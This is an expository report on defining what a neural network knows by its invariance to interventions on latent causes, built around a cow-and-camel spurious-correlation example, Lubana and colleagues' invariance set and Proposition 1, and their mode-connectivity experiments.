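# Defining what a neural network knows by how it responds to changes in the latent causes of its data

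## Latent causes, interventions, counterfactual inputs and invariance

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a photograph and outputs a category. Defining what the network has learned is harder than measuring how often it is right, and researchers have proposed several definitions. Some of these start from the causes of the data. For example, the shape of an object and the background behind it both affect how a photograph looks, and researchers can ask how the network's output responds when one of those causes changes and the other stays the same.

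Two classifiers are trained to sort photographs into cows and camels. In every training photograph, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. One classifier relies on the animal's shape, the other on the ground behind it. Neither makes any errors on the training photographs or on new photographs from the same source, so their scores are no evidence that the first knows cows from camels while the second only knows grass from sand.

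The cow in the pasture is a stock example in this field. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) adds the test case of a purple cow on the moon, which a classifier should still label "cow". *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition of what a network has learned on the same contrast between a network that relies on shape and one that relies on background.

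### Why test accuracy does not separate them

Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random held-out part of the data. The held-out photographs come from the same source as the rest, so they also show cows on grass, and both classifiers pass the test.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a skin lesion classifier came to rely on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried a doctor's judgement, possibly based on information missing from the image, so the best-scoring classifier had to use it. In the cow and camel case, by contrast, a perfect shape-based classifier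 exists and scores as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure favours it. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a network's starting point, could produce predictors with equal held-out accuracy but different behaviour elsewhere.

Real networks are rarely as pure as the two in the example, but networks with similar scores can still behave quite differently. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, some from the same class of object and some from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second measures how much a network depends on a matching background. Two networks with 77.2% and 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had drops of 11.9 and 6.0 percentage points. The two also differ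 in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it does show that accuracy was a poor guide to how much they relied on background.

Vision models still depend on scene context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted into increasingly unrelated scenes. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. When the object was removed, six representative models still named it 13.3% of the time on average.

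### The process behind the data

To say exactly what "relying on shape" means, one needs a description of where the photographs come from. A latent variable is an unobserved factor that helps to determine the data. The example has two: z₁, the shape (cow or camel), and z₂, the background (grass or sand). Together they form the latent vector z = (z₁, z₂). The data-generating process G turns a latent vector into an input and a label:

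x = G_X(z), y = G_Y(z).

Here G_X(cow, sand) is a photograph of a cow on sand and G_Y(cow, sand) is the label "cow". The label depends only on z₁. Two shapes and two backgrounds make four possible images, but the data contain only two of them.

| Image | In the data? | Label y | Shape-based classifier | Background-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | No | cow | cow | camel |
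| Camel on grass | No | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | camel | camel | camel |

The classifiers agree on the two images that occur and disagree on the two that don't.

G_Y makes background a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The two images in the data fit a rule about ground cover just as well as the intended rule, so someone has to specify the task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a "shortcut" feature, a term that *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats as largely synonymous with "spurious".

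Lubana and colleagues also assume that G_X is invertible, so that each input comes from exactly one latent vector, and that the process draws each latent variable independently of the rest. The four images satisfy the first assumption. The second fits the example badly, because the difficulty there is that shape and background go together. Sauer and Geiger object to the independence assumption because factors may be correlated in the training data and some combinations may never occur. In their experiments, Lubana and colleagues get around the problem by adding an artificial latent variable and tying its value to the label.

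### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

Three questions about the four images sound alike but have different answers. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the data, and cows appear on grass and camels on sand only because of where the photographers happened to travel.

Someone who observes can ask what share of the photographs with sand in them show a camel. All of them do.

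An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the process runs as before. If a crew spreads sand under every animal before photographing it, half the pictures will show camels, because the sand doesn't affect which animal turns up. In the usual notation, P(camel | sand) = 1 but P(camel | do(sand)) = ½.

A counterfactual question is about one particular photograph, for example what a photograph of a cow on grass would have looked like if the ground had been sand. The answer is a single image of that cow on sand. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) states that counterfactuals, unlike interventions, are relative to a factual observation.

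*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy with counterfactuals at the top. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the ones below, but the reverse does not hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that data from one level virtually always leave the higher levels undetermined.

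The step from observation to intervention is fairly intuitive, since a shop may not be able to predict from sales at the old price what will happen when it doubles the price. The step from intervention to counterfactual is less intuitive. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that two models can give the same results under interventions but imply different counterfactuals. In a variant of the earlier example, the four images are equally common. Process A tosses one coin to choose the animal and another to choose the ground. Process B tosses the same coins but reverses the first whenever the ground is sand, so that heads gives a cow on grass and a camel on sand. Both processes produce each image a quarter of the time. If the ground is always set to sand, both produce cows half the time, and if the animal is fixed, both produce grass half the time. But for a given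 photograph of a cow on grass, process A implies that the animal would still have been a cow if the ground had been sand, while process B implies that it would have been a camel. No amount of observation or experiment can distinguish the two processes. The natural answer, that the cow stays a cow, therefore rests on an assumption about which latent variables the process uses.

### Making a counterfactual input

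A counterfactual input is the input that the process would have produced had one or more latent variables taken other values. Lubana and colleagues construct it in three steps. First recover the latent vector from the photograph, z = G_X⁻¹(x), which here gives (cow, grass). Then change one coordinate, an operation they call a unit intervention, to get (cow, sand). Then run the process forward on the new vector. Writing A₂ for the change of background, the whole construction is

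x′ = G_X(A₂(G_X⁻¹(x))).

The procedure was used in causal inference before it was applied to neural networks, and its steps there are called abduction, action and prediction. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure answers an observational question if the action step is empty, and an interventional one if the abduction step is empty, because nothing then ties the result to a particular case. Even with abduction, the evidence may be compatible with several values of the hidden variables, in which case the counterfactual is a probability distribution over outcomes. Lubana and colleagues assume invertibility largely because it rules out this ambiguity.

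Photographs do not come with an inverse. Sauer and Geiger avoid the first step by working with images that they generate themselves. Their generator has separate networks for shape, texture and background, and a fixed formula combines the results:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

The mask m equals 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, f holds the object's texture, b is the background, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Replacing b changes only the pixels outside the mask. Since Sauer and Geiger drew the random numbers behind each image, they can hold those fixed, change the background and get a true counterfactual of the generated picture. They report that classifiers trained on these counterfactual images did better than classifiers trained on interventional images, which use each random draw for only one image. They guess that counterfactuals give a more stable training signal.

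The formula also shows where invertibility fails for a real photograph. The grass hidden behind the cow leaves no trace in x, so nobody can recover b in full. This matters little for swapping the background, but it does matter for swapping the animal, because a camel covers different pixels from a cow and some of the hidden grass has to appear. Bersch and colleagues faced this problem when building their test set. They used an image-completion model, under human supervision, to fill in the area behind each removed object, and kept the 1,137 backgrounds that passed inspection. Such an image is a plausible substitute for the counterfactual, but a network may be responding partly to the editing.

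### What can stay the same

A network with parameters θ outputs the prediction f(x; θ) for an input x. The network is invariant to an intervention if its predictions stay the same when the intervention changes x to x′, so that f(x′; θ) = f(x; θ). It is sensitive to a latent variable if its predictions change when that variable changes. In the table, the shape-based classifier is invariant to changes of background and sensitive to shape, and the reverse is true of the background-based classifier.

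Invariance is not always desirable. The background-based classifier, for example, is invariant to changes in the object it is supposed to classify. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this "excessive invariance" and warns that modern models can be invariant to almost all the features that people would use to classify an image.

"Stays the same" can refer to the prediction, the average loss or the internal representation, and authors do not always distinguish between them. Lubana and colleagues formally define it in terms of loss, illustrate the definition with predictions, and later describe a training method that produces invariant representations.

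The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and it is usually averaged over a dataset. An average can stay the same when individual changes cancel out. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs right, and after a change of background it corrects ten of its old errors and makes ten new ones. Its accuracy is still 80%, although twenty predictions have changed. The same can happen with average loss. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shifted evaluations, which compare average performance on two distributions, from contrastive evaluations, which compare the outputs on matched versions of the same input. Only a contrastive evaluation would reveal the twenty changes. The loss can also change when the chosen category stays the same. If the probability of "cow" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer is still "cow", but the standard loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.01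 to 0.51.

The representation h(x) is the set of internal activations that the network computes on the way to its output. If the output depends on x only through h(x), an unchanged representation guarantees an unchanged prediction. But the prediction can also stay the same when the representation changes. For example, according to *SpurAudio* (2026), background noise in sound recordings mostly affected the length of a network's internal vectors, while the sound of interest mostly affected their direction. A final stage that compares only directions therefore discards much of the background information and performs better when the background changes. Its predictions are much less sensitive to the background than the representation is.

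Information about shape can also be lost between a network's internal layers and its output. Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and, in this version, gathers the evidence in one summary vector. In some of the network's errors, many patches pointed to the correct object. The correct category was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. Bersch and colleagues say they have not established the cause.

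### What "knowledge" means here

Cases like that one make the word "know" awkward, because it is unclear whether the transformer knew that there was a cow in the picture. Here, knowledge means what a network has learned and can use, and it does not imply belief, understanding or awareness. The definition includes "can use" because the form in which a system stores information limits what the information is good for. Pearl (2020) makes this point about statistics in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, arguing that a system that stores only conditional probabilities cannot predict the effects of actions, however much data those probabilities are based on.

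There are three ways to define what a neural network knows in terms of the latent causes of its data. The invariance account is based on which interventions on the latent variables leave the network's predictions unchanged. The world-model account is based on an internal state that corresponds to the latent variables and helps produce the output. The third account is based on how the network's parameters would have differed if it had been trained in a world where the latent variables took other values.

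## Knowledge as the set of interventions that leave predictions unchanged

The invariance account starts from the idea that knowledge carries over to new circumstances. Someone who knows what a cow is can recognise one in a desert. In *Knowledge as Invariance*, a white paper from the Bavarian research institute fortiss, Sagel, Sahu and colleagues (2020) argued that learning machines should meet the same standard, but they gave no definition that one could apply to a particular network. Lubana and colleagues later supplied one for a different purpose. They were asking whether low-loss paths through parameter space connect networks that rely on different attributes, so they had to define when two networks rely on the same ones.

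### The fortiss white paper

Sagel and colleagues use a ranking of data, information, knowledge and wisdom, from least to most abstract. They place the deep learning of 2020 mostly at the level of information, because a typical network extracts just enough rules from its data to answer one fixed question, such as whether an image contains a cat. Knowledge has to be more adaptable. They appeal to the common view that only transfer tasks, meaning problems that differ from the practised ones, can verify that someone has it. In their view, a system becomes knowledgeable by becoming invariant to the skill, the data distribution and the syntax of the data.

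Invariance to the skill means that a system should be able to use what it has learned for more than one task. People who have sorted pictures of edible plants into fruits, vegetables and nuts can sort them again into roots, leaves and seeds after reading the botanical definitions. A network would typically have to relearn all its parameters to make the same switch.

Sagel and colleagues use the cows and camels to illustrate invariance to the data distribution. They suppose that photographs come from different environments e, each with its own average loss L^e(θ). Minimising the average over all environments requires knowing how common each environment is. Training data could reveal this only if they already represented the test environments, in which case there would be no new circumstances to handle. An alternative is to split the network into a first stage that transforms the image and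 a second stage that classifies the result, and to look for a first stage that makes the same second stage best in every environment. Replacing the background with neutral pixels would do this, though Sagel and colleagues point out that this assumes environments differ mainly in their backgrounds.

Syntax, in their sense, is the way in which data encode a meaning, for example the position of an object in an image or the order in which someone lists the members of a set. Here they can report an exact result. A function f of a set X ignores the order of its members if and only if it has the form

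f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the members x of X, and φ and ρ are suitable functions. The sum is the same in any order, so an engineer can build this invariance into the network before any training takes place.

Only invariance to the data distribution concerns what happens to a prediction when a cause of the data changes. Invariance to the skill is closer to reusability, since the answers are supposed to change with the question. The two can conflict, because a network that has discarded information about the background can't later learn to tell where a photograph was taken.

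In their white paper, Sagel and colleagues use the word "knowledge" only for what a system acquires itself. Researchers in a neighbouring field, informed machine learning, use it for validated information that an expert writes down and gives to the system. In the cow and camel case, Sagel and colleagues would train the network so that the background does not affect its answer, whereas researchers in informed machine learning would look for a way to tell it that the scenery has changed. This makes the white paper a natural starting point for asking what a network has learned. But it gives no procedure for finding out, and Sagel and colleagues say that there is no universally accepted measure of how well a network generalises beyond its training distribution.

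### From latent variables to the set I(θ)

With m independent latent variables and an invertible G_X, Lubana and colleagues can change several variables behind a photograph x at once. If Aᵢ^α is the unit intervention that sets the i-th variable to the value α, the counterfactual map is

E(x; A₁^α₁, …, Aₘ^αₘ) = G_X(Aₘ^αₘ(… A₁^α₁(G_X⁻¹(x)) …)).

Variables not on the list keep their values. Each intervention sets a different variable, so the order doesn't matter, and together they can turn any image the process generates into any other.

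A unit intervention needs to act on a single variable and set its value. Otherwise, in an example from Lubana and colleagues, one intervention might rotate an object and also change something the network ignores, while another rotates the object back by the same angle. The network's answer would stay the same after both, even though the network is sensitive to rotation.

Their definition of invariance compares two averages. A network is invariant to Aᵢ if

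L(f(D; θ)) = E_α L(f(E(D; Aᵢ^α); θ)).

The left side is the average loss on the dataset D. The right side is the average loss after the intervention changes the i-th latent variable in every example, also averaged over the values α that the variable could take.

The map E changes the inputs but not the labels, and the definition would fail if it changed both. Suppose a camel replaces the cow in a photograph. If the label also changed to "camel", the shape-based classifier would be correct both before and after the swap, so its loss would stay the same and it would count as invariant to shape. If the label stays "cow", the classifier's loss goes up, and the definition correctly classes it as sensitive to shape.

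The formula also differs slightly from the sentence that introduces it. The sentence says the counterfactuals must not increase the loss, whereas the formula requires the two losses to be equal. These conditions are equivalent for a classifier that makes no errors on the original data. But if a classifier swaps the two labels, changing the shape at random would reduce its error rate from 100% to 50%, so it would be invariant to shape according to the sentence but sensitive to shape according to the formula.

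The set I(θ) contains all the unit interventions to which the network with parameters θ is invariant. If A₁ changes the shape and A₂ changes the background, the shape-based classifier has I(θ) = {A₂} and the background-based classifier has I(θ) = {A₁}. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). With m latent variables there are 2ᵐ possible sets, so the definition sorts all networks, whatever their size or design, into at most 2ᵐ groups.

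### From mechanisms to knowledge

Reading I(θ) as an account of what a network knows extends the work of Lubana and colleagues, who define similarity of mechanisms and discuss knowledge only to draw a contrast. Some researchers edit a network to correct a single fact, such as the name of the current British prime minister, and try to leave its other answers alone. Lubana and colleagues describe this as changing factual knowledge, whereas they aim to change the rules by which a network makes its predictions. I(θ) suits such general rules much better than it suits single facts. After a successful edit, the network gives a new name for the prime minister but probably depends on the same latent variables as before, so I(θ) would not change.

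Lubana and David Krueger also worked on the extension, *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu et al., 2023). It studies knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Earlier studies had found that students often make different errors from their teachers, even though the name implies that knowledge passes between them. Wu and colleagues propose that, for knowledge to have been passed on, the student's outputs should match the teacher's when the latent variables change. Agreement on the distillation data is not enough, because those data may contain several attributes that predict the label, and the student may match the teacher's outputs by using a different attribute.

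This account is attractive because I(θ) depends only on a network's behaviour. The student and teacher have different numbers of parameters, so we can't compare them weight by weight. Such a comparison can mislead even between networks of the same design. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of parameters, as does doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of another in a suitable network, but neither operation changes any predictions, so I(θ) stays the same.

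The set I(θ) of interventions that leave a network's predictions unchanged is also more informative than a count of disagreements. Researchers sometimes compare two networks by their prediction mismatch, the number of test examples on which they give different answers. A count of 400 out of 10,000 doesn't show which new photographs will cause trouble. But an engineer who knows that only one of the networks is sensitive to background can avoid using that one in a desert. This seems to be the best reason for using the word "knowledge". When we say that someone knows cows from camels, we are partly predicting that they will still get it right when the scenery changes, and I(θ) makes that prediction testable.

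The account depends on someone listing the relevant latent variables. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular trigger appears in the input, and reports that existing similarity measures fail to detect it when given only clean data or weights. I(θ) would also fail to detect it if the trigger were not among the listed variables. The paper's alternative uses the weights and needs no data, but it applies only to networks with a special kind of activation function. It also compares the internal logic of networks, which is a different sense of "mechanism".

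Another objection is that the account is too narrow. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* treats shared invariance as one of several things a student may pick up from its teacher. The student may also pick up where the teacher locates an object in an image and its vulnerability to particular adversarial images (images altered to cause errors). Some of these could perhaps be described as further latent variables, but it is not obvious that all of them could.

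### What the response function adds

Composing the network with the process that generates its inputs gives the response function

r(z) = f(G_X(z)).

The function r takes a latent vector z and returns the network's answer to the corresponding image. A network's predictions are invariant to Aᵢ if r(z) never depends on zᵢ. So r determines which interventions leave the predictions unchanged, but it can't be recovered from the list of those interventions.

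Four response functions fit the cow and camel data. A function that fits must label the cow on grass a cow and the camel on sand a camel, but it can assign either label to each of the other two images.

| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | I(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cow | camel | {A₂} |
| Go by background | camel | cow | {A₁} |
| Answer "camel" only for a camel on sand | cow | cow | empty |
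| Answer "cow" only for a cow on grass | camel | camel | empty |

The last two rules depend on both shape and background, so I(θ) is empty for both and they count as mechanistically similar, even though they disagree on every image missing from the data. Such cases are common. Two binary latent variables and two possible answers allow sixteen response functions, and ten of these depend on both variables and so share the empty set.

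The same thing happens when networks rely on shape alone. Suppose the process can also generate bison and llamas, which never occur in the training photographs. One network groups the bison with the cows and the llamas with the camels, and another does the opposite. Both ignore the background and classify every cow and camel correctly, so they have the same I(θ) even though they have learned different things about shape.

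These networks differ in the level sets of r, the groups of latent vectors that receive the same answer. The first network puts a cow and a bison in the same level set on any background, and the second does the same with a cow and a llama. I(θ) records only that the background doesn't affect the grouping.

I(θ) also doesn't record how strongly a network responds to an intervention. Xiao and colleagues compared two ImageNet networks, one of which depended on a matching background about twice as much as the other. Neither is invariant to A₂, so I(θ) doesn't reflect this difference. Hardly any real network will have exactly equal losses before and after an intervention, so anyone who uses the definition has to choose a tolerance, and the contents of I(θ) will depend on that choice.

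Wu and colleagues switch between these standards. Sometimes they ask for the same outputs under counterfactual changes, which in effect requires the student to have the teacher's response function. Elsewhere they ask only for the same set of invariances. In the table, a student that follows the third rule would pass the weaker test but fail the stronger one if its teacher followed the fourth rule.

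The coarser description is worth keeping for practical reasons. With twenty binary latent variables, r has 1,048,576 values, while I(θ) consists of twenty yes-or-no answers. One can also compare I(θ) across networks that sort images into different categories, even though it makes no sense to ask whether their outputs are equal. I(θ) is best seen as a summary of which variables matter to a network, and r is needed to describe how they matter.

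### Testing one latent variable at a time

Twenty latent variables have more than a million combinations of interventions, so the summary would be of little use if computing it required testing them all. Lubana and colleagues argue in their Proposition 1 that testing the twenty unit interventions is enough, because a network is invariant to the composition of Aᵢ and Aⱼ if and only if it is invariant to each.

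To prove this, we apply Aⱼ to an image x and then Aᵢ to the result. Because the network is invariant to Aᵢ, its answer is the same as for the image changed only by Aⱼ. Because the network is also invariant to Aⱼ, that answer is the same as its answer for x.

The first of these steps relies on invariance to Aᵢ at an image that Aⱼ has already altered. If such images never occur in the data, invariance on the data does not guarantee invariance there. Three redundant cues are enough to show the problem. The example and its arithmetic were worked out for this report to check the proposition, and are not taken from the works cited.

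Suppose that each image contains three binary cues that always equal its label, so the only combinations in the data are 000 and 111. A classifier that takes a majority vote among the cues makes no errors. Replacing any one cue with a coin toss still causes no errors, because the other two match the label and outvote it. The classifier is therefore invariant to all three unit interventions by the definition of Lubana and colleagues. But replacing two cues with coin tosses makes the classifier wrong whenever both tosses disagree with the label. This happens 25% of the time, although Proposition 1 implies that the error rate should be zero.

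Judged by unit interventions alone, this classifier uses none of the cues. In fact they are all it uses.

This result requires at least three cues. With two, the image 01 is one change away from 00 and from 11, so a classifier invariant to both changes would have to label it both 0 and 1. The cow and camel example does not produce the result because its only cues are shape and background. But photographs contain more than two cues. Sauer and Geiger's generator has separate components for shape, texture and background, and a network that took a vote among those three could pass a test of each one while depending on them jointly.

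The proposition resembles the intersection property in probability theory. Under this property, if A adds no information about X once B is known, and B adds none once A is known, then A and B together give no information about X. If A, B and X are three copies of one coin toss, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that some discrete distributions violate the property.

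Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, showed that for variables with a continuous density, the rule holds for every X exactly when any pair of values (a, b) that occurs can be reached from any other by changing one variable at a time, with every intermediate pair also occurring. Peters was writing about inferring causes from data and did not draw the parallel with neural networks. The three-cue data present the same kind of obstacle, because changing any one cue in 000 gives a combination that does not occur, so 111 cannot be reached from 000.

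The independence assumption excludes the majority-vote case, in which all three cues equal the label. If the cues vary independently and each takes both values, all eight combinations occur in the data. Invariance on the data must then cover images such as 101, where changing the first cue changes the vote. Proposition 1 therefore holds under the paper's assumptions, provided that invariance refers to individual predictions, as it does in the proof.

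The proof requires only that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which is a weaker condition than full independence. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chance can be very small. Suppose that each cue matches the label 99% of the time and that, given the label, the cues' errors are independent. The second column of error rates shows how the same majority vote performs in this case.

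| Cues replaced by coin tosses | Error rate if the cues always match the label | Error rate if each cue matches 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.03% |
| One | 0% | 1.0% |
| Two | 25% | 25.5% |
| Three | 50% | 50% |

Strictly speaking, the classifier in the second column is sensitive to every cue, but an experimenter who saw one percentage point of extra error would probably attribute it to noise and call the classifier invariant.

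The artificial cues in Lubana and colleagues' own experiments, such as a small box whose position depends on the class of the image, do not satisfy the independence assumption, because each cue is correlated with whatever else determines the class. They describe the latent variables behind the cue and the natural image as independent, which is true in the sense that an experimenter can change either without changing the other. This is enough to make a counterfactual image, but Proposition 1 also requires the data to cover the combinations of latent values, and a cue tied perfectly to the label rules out most of them. An appendix to the paper explicitly allows latent variables to correlate.

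Lubana and colleagues could reply that training rarely produces a majority vote. They rely on earlier findings of a simplicity bias: a network trained on several predictive attributes tends to use the simplest and ignore the rest. If that were always so, I(θ) would contain every intervention except the one on the simplest attribute, and testing interventions one at a time would find that set. The argument is reasonable when one attribute is clearly the simplest, but it is little help when three cues are equally simple.

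Wu and colleagues' definition handles redundancy better. Under it, a network uses a set of latent variables as its mechanism on a given example if fixing those variables fixes the prediction, whatever values the rest take. For the majority vote on 111, fixing only the first cue is not enough, because the other two could outvote it, but fixing any two cues is. The definition thus identifies three pairs, each sufficient by itself, which accurately describes a majority vote. However, adding variables to a sufficient set always gives another sufficient set, so the complete list of latent variables qualifies for every network. One would have to restrict the definition to the smallest sets, and finding them means testing combinations of variables, which Proposition 1 was supposed to avoid.

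### Average loss and individual predictions

The majority vote is a counterexample to Proposition 1 even for individual predictions, since changing any one cue in 000 or 111 does not change the answer. With average loss, individual changes can also cancel out, which becomes a serious problem when the latent variables are independent.

If the four images of cows and camels are equally common, shape and background are independent. The background-based classifier then misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass, so its error rate is 50%. If each photograph's background is chosen again by coin toss, half of the photographs get a different background, and the classifier changes its answer for all of them. These changes correct as many errors as they introduce, so the error rate and the average loss stay the same. According to the formula, the classifier is therefore invariant to background,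 even though background is the only thing it responds to.

If the background is independent of everything else, including the label, and the intervention draws new backgrounds from the same distribution as the old ones, then the altered dataset has the same statistics as the original. Every possible network therefore has the same average loss on both, so passing the test gives no evidence about what the network knows.

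Lubana and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they focus on networks with a loss close to zero. If all four images occur and a classifier labels them all correctly, it must be using shape. But then every classifier that fits the data gives the same answers, so there is no hidden reliance on background to find. The definition becomes useful when the data leave out some combinations, as when cows appear only on grass, but Proposition 1's guarantee no longer holds under those conditions.

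The invariance account can avoid both problems by defining invariance through the response function instead of the average loss. Under this definition, a network is invariant to Aᵢ if changing zᵢ leaves r(z) the same for every combination of the other latent variables, including combinations that don't occur in the data. Proposition 1 then holds without any assumption about how the process draws its latent variables. The background-based classifier counts as sensitive to background, and the majority vote counts as sensitive to all three cues, which is surely right. A classifier that always outputs "cow" is still invariant to everything, but that is a separate objection.

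This requires more testing. Twenty binary latent variables still give only twenty interventions, but each can start from 524,288 combinations of the other variables. An experimenter could sample these combinations by setting the other variables at random before changing the one under test. For the majority vote, flipping one cue after randomising the other two changes the answer half the time, so a few dozen trials would almost certainly expose the dependence. But the experimenter would need a process that can produce images such as 101, which the training data never contained.

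## What the invariance account found in networks trained on known causes

To make an image that the training data never contained, an experimenter has to control at least one of its causes. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, Lubana and colleagues controlled one by adding an artificial cue to standard datasets of small pictures. They could then remove the cue, change it, or keep it and swap the picture around it.

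### Three datasets and four tests

Lubana and colleagues built their simplest dataset from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as planes and cats. They added a box three pixels wide whose position depended on the category, so a network could classify the photographs just by locating the box. Their second dataset used CIFAR-100, whose hundred categories can be numbered with two digits. The colour of the box gave the first digit and its position gave the second, so neither was enough by itself to identify the category. In the third dataset, Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 photograph sits next to a picture of a garment whose type corresponds to the photograph's category.

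The cues are deliberately easy to detect, so simplicity bias should lead a network that sees both a box and a photograph to learn mostly the box. The networks learned to ignore the photographs when every training image had a cue, but when only 60% had one, they still had to learn something about photographs to classify the other 40%.

Each trained network then went through four tests. The table shows how two idealised networks would score on these tests with CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

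| Test | What changes | Uses only the photograph | Uses only the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | Nothing | High | High |
| Cue removed | The box disappears | High | About 10% |
| Cue randomised | The box moves to a random position | High | About 10% |
| Image randomised | Another photograph replaces the original, but the box and label stay | About 10% | High |

If randomising the cue doesn't change the score, the intervention on the cue belongs in I(θ), the set of interventions to which the network is invariant. The same applies to randomising the image. The test without a cue is less informative, because a missing box gives no evidence about the category, whereas a misplaced box points to a wrong one. A network can therefore do well when the box is missing and badly when it is misplaced.

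These tests treat the whole photograph as a single cause, so shape, background and texture all change together when one photograph replaces another. A network that matched the third column perfectly could still be using the sky to tell planes from cats.

### Walking from one network to another

Lubana and colleagues used these networks to study the geometry of the loss. One can treat a network's parameters as the coordinates of a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and picture the loss at each point, on a given dataset, as the height of the ground. Training moves the point downhill until the loss is close to zero. Two training runs usually end in different places, and they asked whether a path connects the two without climbing.

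Suppose a path γ(t) starts at θ₁ when t = 0 and ends at θ₂ when t = 1. The two networks are mode connected along the path if, for every t in between,

L(f(D; γ(t))) ≤ (1 − t) L(f(D; θ₁)) + t L(f(D; θ₂)).

The right side is a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. If both are near zero, the loss has to stay near zero everywhere between them. A barrier is a stretch where the loss rises above that average.

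The simplest path is a straight line, γ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂. Halfway along it, every parameter is the average of its values in the two networks. A quadratic path bends towards a third point, θ₁₂:

γ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ₁₂ + t² θ₂.

Experimenters train θ₁₂ by repeatedly picking points on the curve and adjusting θ₁₂ to lower the loss there. A straight path has nothing to adjust, so it is a much stricter test.

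It can be too strict, because a barrier may appear between networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with two neurons that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) computes the absolute value of x when its weights are (1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives the weights (−1, 1) and the same function. But the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. To avoid this, researchers first reorder the neurons of one network to match the other as well as possible. Finding the best order is computationally intractable, so Lubana and colleagues matched neurons greedily, one layer at a time. If a barrier remains, the search may have missed a better order.

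They trained pairs of networks, one on images with cues and the other on images without, using two standard designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-13. The network trained without cues ignores them, so it can also classify images that have them. In all three datasets, they found quadratic low-loss paths between networks with different mechanisms, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. Along a quadratic path, the networks' loss stayed low on the data used to find the path, but their scores on altered images changed.

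An earlier theorem, on which Lubana and colleagues rely, shows that for certain activation functions, a network with at least one more neuron per layer than it needs has a single connected region of zero loss. The theorem applies whatever mechanism a classifier uses, whether shape-based or background-based. The existence of a low-loss path is therefore unsurprising, and only the path's simplicity could be informative.

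### What a missing straight path implies

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks that fit the same dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. Equivalently, if two networks fit the data and have the same I(θ), a straight low-loss path joins them once these symmetries are allowed for.

This is a strong claim because I(θ) is coarse. It would apply even to the two cow-and-camel rules, which both have an empty I(θ) but disagree on every image missing from the data.

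The conjecture does not imply that networks joined by a straight path have similar mechanisms. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, claimed this, but a simple linear predictor refutes it as a general rule. In this example, the shape s and the background b are coded as +1 or −1, and both always equal the label y. The predictor outputs w₁s + w₂b. With weights (1, 0) it uses only shape, and with weights (0, 1) it uses only background. On the straight line between them the output is (1 − t)y + ty = y, so the loss is zero throughout, although the two predictors use different attributes. In the published version, Lubana and colleagues accept that such cases exist but expect them to be rare in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, also cautions that the absence of a barrier does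 not guarantee the same mechanism.

A theorem about a much simpler network supports the conjecture. The network has one hidden layer and outputs the average of its neurons, each of which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. The data contain several attributes that predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes. Lubana and colleagues argue that if two such networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of neurons gives a straight low-loss path between them.

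If the loss is zero along the whole path, the output for each training input must stay constant. When a neuron switches on or off along a straight path, its contribution bends upwards, and no other neuron's contribution can bend downwards to compensate. So no neuron can switch, and each training input must activate the same neurons at both ends of the path. Lubana and colleagues then argue that attributes of different complexity need neurons that are active with different frequencies, so the active neurons at the two ends can't match.

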